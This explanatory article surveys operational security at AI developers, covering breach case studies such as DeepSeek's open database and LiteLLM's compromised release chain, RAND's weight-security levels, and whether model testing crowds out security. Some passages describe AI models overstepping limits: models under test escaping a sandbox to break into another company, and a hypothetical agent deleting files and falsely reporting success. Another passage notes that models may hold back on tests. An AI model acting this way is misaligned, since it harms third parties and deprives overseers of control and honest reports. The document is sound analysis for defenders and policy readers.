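# Operational security at AI developers, and whether testing model behaviour crowds it out

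## What is operational security at an AI developer, and how does it differ from testing a model?

Operational security at an AI developer means protecting its systems, staff access, credentials, logs, code, data and model weights from theft, leakage and tampering. A behaviour evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, based on its outputs and actions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do both. They publish evaluation results when they release a major model, and outsiders judge them largely by those results. It is much harder for outsiders to see how well these companies secure their servers.

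The term has a narrower official meaning in the US government. NIST's glossary entry for *operations security (OPSEC)* describes a process for denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions, mostly by protecting unclassified evidence that could reveal a sensitive activity. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish applied the short form, "opsec", to leaked model weights and sabotage of research at AI laboratories. This wider sense suits AI developers because their most valuable assets are files.

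Security specialists usually divide their work into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives an AI example of each: an outsider steals model weights (confidentiality), plants a backdoor in a model (integrity), or knocks a data centre offline (availability). The argument over whether testing crowds out security is mostly about theft and tampering rather than outages.

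### What a developer has to protect

In 2023, the British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in 16 other countries. The guidelines list models, data, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments of what a model can do as assets to protect. Seven assets matter most for a company that trains its own models.

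- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, whereas a thief would pay less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or parts of words).
- Credentials are the passwords, API keys and tokens that let their holder use a system, so a thief can act as the owner or spend the owner's money. An intruder at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, used stolen credentials to consume model credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed.
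- User logs record what people typed and what the model answered, which gives a reader private conversations and sometimes working credentials too.
- Training data is worth stealing for what it cost to collect, but an intruder who can alter it gains more: the model may learn a hidden behaviour, which is far harder to find than a changed line of code.
- Code, including training methods and the design of the model, gives a competitor research it did not pay for and gives an attacker a plan of where the weak points are. Anthropic exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake in March 2026, according to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
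- Unreleased models give an intruder abilities that the developer has not yet decided to make public. In April 2026, the same commentary recounts, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.
- Test environments include the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems. An attacker inside one could falsify results, look for a route into the rest of the company, or read the developer's notes on the worst things the model can do.

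Some of these assets are harder to guard than others. Weights are terabytes in size, so copying them is slow and conspicuous, and most staff who use them never need to read the whole file. A model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorise, as RAND points out, and many more people have to know it. Much training data comes from public sources and was never under the developer's sole control. Test environments are easy to forget because customers never use them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* nevertheless lists evaluation processes, along with training systems, as things to protect during development, so that flaws in them do not spread into the finished product.

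An attacker who gets one asset can often use it to reach another. A log can contain a key, and the key may open the store that holds the model's weights. This is why security people care about mundane lapses, and why Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI.

### What a behaviour evaluation measures

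Evaluations come in two main kinds. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something, such as find a flaw in a program or explain how to grow a pathogen, while propensity tests measure whether it tends to do it. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but refuse whenever somebody asks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes both kinds as black-box tests, in which the tester gives the model a situation, then records and grades its response. Methods for reading a model's internal workings exist, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider them too immature for rigorous safety testing.

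Some of the situations are very simple. In one widely cited test, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained, as the parents asked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that such answers predict much, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary. When a developer connects the same model to email, files and a command line as an agent, it receives a long stream of messy information instead of a tidy paragraph, and it acts instead of picking an option.

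More realistic tests narrow that gap, but another limit remains. If a model succeeds at a task, the tester knows it has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or be holding back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that behavioural testing can establish a minimum for a model's capability, but not a maximum unless the model cooperates.

All these limits concern what evaluations reveal about the model. Evaluations are not designed to assess the company's servers, and a hypothetical company can illustrate the difference between testing a model and securing the servers.

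Ostrel sells a chatbot. Before release, its testers send the model 5,000 requests for help with fraud, weapons and self-harm, and the model refuses them all. That same week, an engineer investigating a fault copies all customer conversations into a new database and leaves it open to the internet without a password. A stranger scanning for such databases reads the conversations and finds an API key in one of the log entries. If the testers reran their requests then, the model would score 100% again, because the test grades only the model's replies and doesn't involve the database.

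Now suppose Ostrel closes the database, replaces the key and passes a strict security review. A month later, a customer asks the model to tidy a shared drive. The model deletes the accounts folder and reports that the job went well. Nobody broke in, and the model had permission to delete files, so a security review of Ostrel's servers would have found nothing wrong. A good behaviour evaluation might have caught the problem.

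The open database example closely resembles a real case. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz looked for weaknesses at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose new model was then in the news. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could query without logging in. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. The exposure had nothing to do with the quality of DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

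A security failure can also invalidate a good evaluation result for a stolen copy of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its public interface carefully but leaves its weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. Filters and usage monitoring apply only to people who use the interface. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model without these protections, so a score measured with the protections in place doesn't apply to that copy.

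### Three claims in one complaint

Model testing and company security have developed as separate fields. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of research about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In all 99 papers on AI red teams, the team attacked an AI component, and none reported the scanning and break-in stages of an ordinary intrusion. None of the 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams reported an attack on an AI component. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, reported in October that the two fields were also clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe.

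After the DeepSeek discovery, Wiz, which sells security products, wrote that attention goes to futuristic threats while "the real dangers often come from basic risks". Complaints like this can combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that developers neglect security, that they neglect it because of evaluations, and that security failures do more harm than bad model behaviour.

Anyone who claims that AI developers neglect operational security has to name the standard they fall short of, such as one of RAND's five security levels, which run from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. The evidence would be audits, the results of simulated attacks, and accounts of breaches detailed enough to show whether the company had skipped a routine precaution. A breach alone is weak evidence, since careful organisations suffer them too, and a year without a known breach is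 weaker still. Expert opinion currently leans towards the view that developers do neglect security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists and concluded that governments, private AI laboratories and others have yet to adopt systematic, sustainable security practices. This conclusion is informed judgement rather than measurement, and several of the contributors work for firms that would sell the remedies. The paper discloses this conflict at length, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check it.

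The claim that behaviour evaluations crowd out security is the hardest to establish, because it means that work on evaluations caused a developer to do less on security, not just that the developer neglected it. Testing the claim requires comparing what a developer spends on security with what it would have spent if it had tested its models less. Useful evidence could include budgets and staff numbers over several years, a comparison of similar companies that test a lot and a little, or a documented case of a security project whose engineers were moved to meet an evaluation deadline. Other explanations, most obviously haste, would also need to be ruled out. NCSC and CISA observed in 2023 that security often becomes a secondary consideration when development moves fast, and they did not mention evaluations as the reason.

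Testing could still plausibly crowd out security, because an evaluation produces a number that a company can publish and a journalist can compare. Security has no such number, or as Schneier (2026) puts it in *On AI Security*, AI still has no "security meter". Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is most relevant to risk, and they find that outside assessments of AI concentrate on capabilities and, increasingly, propensities. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises red teams for focusing on the model at the expense of the application around it. These observations show where assessors look, but not whether developers move money or people to match, which the crowding-out claim depends on.

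Comparing the harm from security failures with the harm from model behaviour requires counting both under the same rules. Realised harm is damage that has already happened to identifiable people or organisations. An exposure, such as the DeepSeek database that researchers found and reported, counts as harm only if somebody used the data in it. Similarly, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a laboratory test has harmed nobody, but one that deletes a customer's accounts has. This count leaves out the future harms that each camp worries about most, such as a hostile state running stolen model weights or a model acting against its developer's wishes on a large scale.

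Developers could neglect security, and security failures could do most of the damage, without evaluations being the cause. Suppose the engineer at Ostrel skipped the password because the product had to launch on Friday. Without the testers and their 5,000 requests, the product would still have launched on Friday with the database open. Ostrel's customers could rightly complain about its security, but cutting the testing budget wouldn't help them. If Ostrel had instead moved its only security engineer onto the testing team, shifting effort back would be the right remedy. Whether developers should move effort from testing to security therefore depends on whether testing caused the neglect, and that is the claim with the least direct evidence so far.

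### When the model under test finds the gap

Both of Ostrel's failures are easy to classify, but a case in which a model under test uses a security gap is harder. Suppose Ostrel wants to know how good its next model is at hacking, so it puts the model in a sandbox and sets it a puzzle. The sandbox connects to one internal server, which supplies software packages and has a security flaw. The model exploits the flaw, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's computers to look for the answer.

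Something close to this happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI draws separate lessons for security and for alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the year's testing failures on faulty test environments, which security standards already several years old would have prevented, and rejects the idea that models outsmarted the people in charge of them.

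In such cases, security failed if a human intruder in the same position could have used the same gap. The model's behaviour failed as well if a model that behaved as its developer intended would have left the gap alone. Both were true at Ostrel, and fixing either fault would have kept the other company safe. Anyone adding up harms therefore has to decide how to classify these incidents. The case that ordinary lapses do the damage is stronger if they count as security failures and weaker if they count as behaviour failures. It is safer to count them separately, since the model was in that sandbox only because the developer was running an evaluation.

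## How have AI developers and their suppliers been breached?

Leaving aside incidents in which a model under test broke out, many of the known breaches at AI companies began with an ordinary mistake, and the intruder rarely had to know much about AI. The mistakes included leaving a database open, publishing a file with a key in it, and giving a supplier more access than the job needed.

Press reports use "leak" and "breach" loosely. Data is exposed when outsiders could reach it and accessed when somebody does, which may or may not lead to harm. Access is often hard to establish because doing so requires records of who connected and what they copied. A company that reports no evidence of access may have checked complete records or may have had none to check.

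The public record also overrepresents open databases relative to stolen research. Security researchers scan the internet for them and publish what they find, often to advertise a product, whereas a thief who copies a company's research has reason to keep quiet.

### Storage and logs left open

DeepSeek's open database is probably the best-known case. Nolan (2025) noted in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that the company's app had just reached number one in Apple's App Store when the news broke in January 2025. Wiz found the database by checking about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses. The earliest log entries dated from 6 January, so the database held at most a few weeks of records. Wiz did not establish how long it had been open or whether anyone else had read it.

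An outsider had full control of the database and so could have changed or deleted records as well as stolen conversations. Depending on the database's settings, an outsider might also have been able to reach passwords and other files on the server. Wiz's researchers listed what the database contained but did not test how much further they could go.

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found a much larger store of files belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), anyone could open the 17.6 million files, which 302.ai kept on Microsoft's cloud. Images, video and audio took up most of the space, but there were also more than 144,000 chat logs. Some contained dates of birth and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves, and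 some came from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had copied anything.

The fault lay in 302.ai's storage, so even perfect security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have protected these conversations. The same was true of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' messages to other companies' models. 404 Media reported that a misconfigured storage service exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. In that case someone certainly accessed the data, because the researcher who found the fault extracted a million messages to analyse.

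Larger companies have made similar mistakes. Researchers on Microsoft's AI team published a link to share training data for image recognition, but it also gave access to private keys, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link exposed 38 terabytes in total, according to Fortune (2023). Wiz discovered the problem in June 2023 and found that the link had been public for almost three years. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk.

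Anthropic had two lapses within a week in March 2026. In one, it kept material for its website in a content-management system that made uploaded files public unless an employee changed the setting. Outsiders could find nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of an unannounced model, Mythos. The draft warned about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic closed public access to the files after a Fortune reporter alerted it, and blamed human error.

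Days later, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code that accidentally included a debugging file. Anyone could use the file to reconstruct the tool's source code, about half a million lines. An outside researcher pointed this out publicly, and people copied the code before Anthropic could withdraw it. Anthropic called it a packaging error rather than a breach, and said the file contained no customer data or credentials. That may well be right, but Anthropic can't undo the exposure of its code to competitors the way it could replace a leaked password.

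Some exposures start with users. In July 2026, Claude conversations shared by public link turned up in search results, according to International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026). The conversations included API keys, CVs and cryptocurrency wallet details. The links were public by design, but someone who sends one to a colleague may not expect a search engine to list it.

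### Keys in public code and logs

A leaked key can expose more than an open database because it gives an intruder access to every system that accepts it. The owner may not notice the intrusion, because someone using a valid key looks like a legitimate user.

In November 2025, Wiz published a study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent privately held AI companies. Its researchers searched GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for keys and other secrets. They checked current code, old versions of files, deleted copies, and code that employees had posted under their own names. They found and verified leaked secrets at 65% of the companies. Some of these secrets could have given access to private models or training data. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply.

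The 65% figure measures exposure, and Wiz did not show that thieves had used the keys. Wiz sells tools for finding such leaks, and it decided what to search for and how to count. It counted a company with one forgotten key the same as a company that exposed its private models, and companies with more programmers have more chances to leak a key. The study had no comparison group of software companies outside AI, so it can't show that AI companies are unusually careless. The Forbes list leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and includes many companies that build products on other developers' models.

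Some organisations never set a proper access key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of about 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests from a company's software to many AI models. Nearly one in ten accepted a default key or required no login. A stranger could have used those installations to run models at the owner's expense.

Programs like LiteLLM, known as gateways, are attractive targets because they hold the keys to every model they connect to. Keys can also leak from them without an attack. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that one of its logging features could record API keys in plain text. Administrators could read the keys in spending logs, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the same records. LiteLLM listed the duration of the fault as unknown.

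### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

In October 2026, an attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to send its users software that stole their credentials. Two LiteLLM employees traced the attack to a mistake the company had made almost five months earlier. Their unusually candid account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), lets an outsider follow each failure in order.

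On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and recognised that the exposed keys had to be revoked. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could go on using it.

An attacker did so on 10 October, 136 days later. The system behind the key was an experiment in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code, so it needed permission to submit those changes to GitHub. It held a login token belonging to the owner of the company's entire GitHub organisation, although LiteLLM could have given it a separate account limited to this task. The attacker took the token and gained control of every repository. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub checks the second factor before it issues this type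 of token and doesn't check it again when the token is used.

Over the next eleven days the attacker collected more credentials. The automated systems that build and test LiteLLM's code had access to other secrets, and the attacker used them to get the tokens of two engineers with wide permissions. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI models.

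The repository that controls releases accepted changes only with approval from a restricted group. The attacker tried to get that approval and failed, so the restriction worked for a while. But the attacker had the owner's token, and an owner can switch such restrictions off.

LiteLLM also normally required approval for a release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company wanted to publish fixes more often, so it had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the approval rule even if the company hadn't relaxed it. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs.

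The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and by 13:23 nobody could download it from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Copies in a second registry stayed available until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Checking the software's signature would not have protected users, since LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version.

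Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. On an infected machine, the malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was checking which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud logins. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense, as happened to the evaluator METR.

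By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. There is good evidence that the attacker stole credentials and tried them, but none yet about what the victims lost. In response, LiteLLM removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier. LiteLLM says customers running its private enterprise release were not affected.

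This was LiteLLM's second such attack in 2026. Dholakia and Jaff report in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers published two malicious versions on 24 March, which were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Martin reported that researchers later linked that campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two alleged members. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that the March attack had affected it, and Meta paused its work with Mercor. LiteLLM strengthened its defences after March and has since explained publicly why those changes didn't prevent the October attack.

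LiteLLM's staff left a task unfinished, gave an experimental system far too much power, and relaxed a rule to publish faster. Nothing in LiteLLM's account suggests that behaviour evaluations played a part.

### Suppliers that hold customers' data

A supplier can expose a developer's data as well as pass on malicious software. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. In November 2025, an attacker broke into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and said the attacker got no conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details.

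OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to watch for fraudulent messages. OpenAI's own systems were not breached, but it had chosen what data to send to Mixpanel. It could have reduced the damage by sending less, since an analytics company can count visits to a page without knowing the visitors' names.

OpenCode, which makes a programming tool that works with several developers' models, held data that a thief could use more directly. In October 2026 it disclosed a breach of its Console service. The breach affected 1.4% of users and may have exposed their API keys for AI models, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk*. Such a breach could expose a customer's OpenAI key even if the customer had protected it carefully everywhere else.

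Some conversations between users of Notion, a note-taking service, and its AI assistant were exposed through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Notion's users had never dealt with Fireworks AI and had little means of judging its security. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported in November that this was the second security incident Fireworks AI had disclosed.

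Attackers can also tamper with a developer's software on its way to customers. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that programmers use to connect to models from Mistral, a French developer, as part of a wider campaign against public software libraries. A program depends on the security of every company whose packages it includes. LiteLLM was unaffected because its software connects to Mistral without that package.

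Contractors create a different problem, because a developer may give them access to products it withholds from the public. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what hackers could do with it. An unauthorised group gained access to the model through a contractor and was still using it when Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks after the release. The group's members said they were not using it for hacking. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

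The Mythos case matters to the argument about crowding out because it involved both evaluation and security. Anthropic had concluded from testing that the model was too dangerous to release widely. It restricted access by controlling who could log in, but a contractor's account was enough to get around this. The breach did not require copying the weights, which would have been a much more serious loss.

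### Security at rented computing providers

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a company that runs trained models on its computers and charges customers to use them. A customer can encrypt a prompt on its way to the provider, but the provider's computer ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the customer has to trust that nobody else reads the decrypted prompt.

A team led by HD Moore at Dragos, a security company, tested whether that trust was justified. The team sent two million prompts containing traceable secrets (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The experiment ran from July to November 2026, and the secrets, which existed nowhere else, included passwords, web addresses and keys to Amazon's cloud (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). If a stranger tried one of the passwords, somebody must have taken it from a prompt.

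The team found intruders at three or more inference providers, one of whom had been there since mid-July. None of the three companies knew about its intruder until Dragos got in touch. This is more troubling than another open database because intruders had actually got in, and one may have gone undetected for months.

Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Cornelißen reports that intermediaries read some prompts and passed some to companies that should not have received them, even when the request specified "zero data retention", which means the provider promises not to keep the prompt after answering it. Customers usually cannot check whether a provider keeps this promise, and keeping it does not stop an intruder from reading prompts as they arrive.

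Three days after Dragos published its results, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models. It notified customers who might have been affected and said that no one had compromised its own systems.

Dragos's method can prove that a prompt leaked but not that a provider is safe, because a thief who copies a prompt and never tries the password in it leaves nothing for the researchers to see. The count of three is therefore a minimum. The experiment also provides little evidence about harm, because the stolen secrets were bait. Real customers presumably sent prompts through the same providers during those months, and nobody has published a count of what they lost.

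Providers must also prevent customers from accessing one another's data. In 2024, Wiz found a flaw at Replicate, another company that runs models for customers. The flaw could have let one customer read other customers' prompts and results, and Replicate fixed it after Wiz reported it. Developers that rent computers for training also need this separation, because their weights and training data may be on machines that another company controls.

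### Intruders and insiders

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. He did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. It reported that OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023, but had not told the FBI or the public because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives believed he was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government.

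Anyone counting breaches at OpenAI during those fifteen months would have missed this one. The breach also caused a dispute inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. The breach gives his warning some support but doesn't settle who was right, because a forum that many employees use is easier to enter than a well-guarded store of model weights.

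In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said they had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

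Both companies agree that outsiders got in, and disagree mainly about how serious it was. If Anthropic's account is correct, the barrier between its office systems and its models worked. But salary records and internal messages would help a spy decide which employees to bribe or impersonate, so an AI developer's office systems need more protection than their contents might suggest.

An insider may not need a technical flaw to steal information. Also in October 2026, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the target was executives' conversations, which encryption and passwords don't protect.

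### Exposure, access and harm compared

The table below counts data that researchers reached as accessed, but identifies the researchers so that readers can distinguish them from criminals. "Not established" means that public accounts document no harm. Some harm may have gone unreported, because people whose conversations leaked may never find out, and a company that paid for a thief's use of AI models has little reason to announce it.

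| Incident | What was exposed | Confirmed access | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of how its technology works | Yes, by a hacker | Loss of confidential design details |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | More than a million log entries, including chats and keys | By Wiz's researchers | Not established |
| Forbes AI 50 study, November 2025 | Secrets at 65% of companies | By Wiz's researchers, who found and verified the secrets | Not established |
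| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI API customers | Yes, an attacker exported them | Loss of customers' privacy; no documented misuse |
| Anthropic's content system, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | By researchers and a journalist | Early disclosure of an unreleased model |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | About half a million lines of source code | Yes, by members of the public | Loss of trade secrets, of unknown value |
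| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credentials on machines that installed two malicious versions | Yes, Mercor confirmed that the attack affected it | Meta paused its work with Mercor |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model on limited release | Yes, by an unauthorised group | Not established |
| Inference providers in the Dragos study, July to November 2026 | Customers' prompts | Yes, by intruders at three or more providers | Not established; the known stolen secrets were bait |
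| 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including chat logs | By Cybernews's researchers | Not established |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | Possibly API keys, with 1.4% of users affected | Breach confirmed; theft of keys uncertain | Not established |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Credentials on machines that installed the malicious version | Yes, the attacker tested stolen logins | Clean-up costs at LiteLLM; no customer had confirmed a breach by 26 October |
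| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Customer contact and account details; salary records and messages, according to Cathedral | By Cathedral's AI agents | Loss of some customers' privacy; no documented misuse |
| OpenAI conference room, October 2026 | Executives' conversations | Alleged; the engineer denies the charge | Not established |
| Fireworks AI, November 2026 | Customer data and some Notion AI conversations | Not established | Not established |

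## Have model weights been stolen, and what would it take to protect them?

At least two sets of model weights have leaked to the public, both after their developers had shared the models with outsiders. No confirmed theft of weights from a leading developer's own systems had become public by early December 2026.

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers and government organisations access to LLaMA, its language model. By March the model had leaked to the message board 4chan, and anyone could download, alter and run it, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). Meta said the leak would not change its practice of sharing research openly.

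In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B also appeared on 4chan. In early tests by users, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for the leak, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

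Several breaches in 2026 came closer to a developer's or supplier's own machines. Fireworks AI, the company whose breach exposed Notion users' conversations, said that criminals had reached its development machines in October through a cloud provider. They took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The "other" data may or may not include model weights.

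People noticed Miqu because somebody had posted it for them to try. They would probably also notice if a leading developer's current weights were circulating openly, so it is fairly safe to conclude that none are. A thief would keep quiet, and the developer might never find out, since copying a file leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Whether a government or a discreet competitor has a copy is therefore unknown, and the lack of public reports is not evidence that one does.

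### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of how well developers protect their weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. The research team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include extortion, picking up electromagnetic signals from equipment, and military takeover. One method needs only a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

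RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for capable states. Each security level describes the protection a developer needs against the matching class of attacker and includes all the controls from the levels below.

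| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
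| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outbound data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The largest change comes between SL3 and SL4. A developer at SL3 can rely on well-designed software to stop people copying the weights. At SL4, RAND assumes that a state may know of flaws in that software years before anyone else, so the most important limits have to be built into hardware. With confidential computing, for example, the processor protects the weights even while it is using them, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. SL5 also disconnects stored weights from the outside world. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve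 SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The scale is based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about its upper end. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of staff authorised to use them is cut to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

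On RAND's scale, strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A developer could spend heavily on guards and encryption and still lose its weights because someone left a second copy on a less secure server. Protecting the weights also does not protect the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to knowledge of how to build better models, which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. The hacker who entered OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took this kind of information without accessing the weights.

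### What level have developers reached?

Developers do not publicly state their level on RAND's scale, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would mean they could stop criminals and insiders but not determined states. Some may be below that level, because the speaker in the FAR.AI talk said researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which RAND's benchmark rules out at SL2.

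The companies' own statements are hard to compare with the scale. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 controls as part of its ASL-3 standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included a rule that two people must authorise access to weights.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison from August 2025, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI had not yet written its planned standard. According to the comparison, none of the companies was on track to stop states by the time AI dramatically sped up AI research. The comparison is more than a year old, so some of these plans may have changed.

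Work on SL5 has moved from a list of controls to a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need it. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft says this doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

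Under the draft, a developer would put its most capable models in "weight enclaves", groups of computers on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Staff could not bring wireless devices into secure areas. Capability thresholds would determine which models needed this protection, so a developer would still have to test its models' capabilities.

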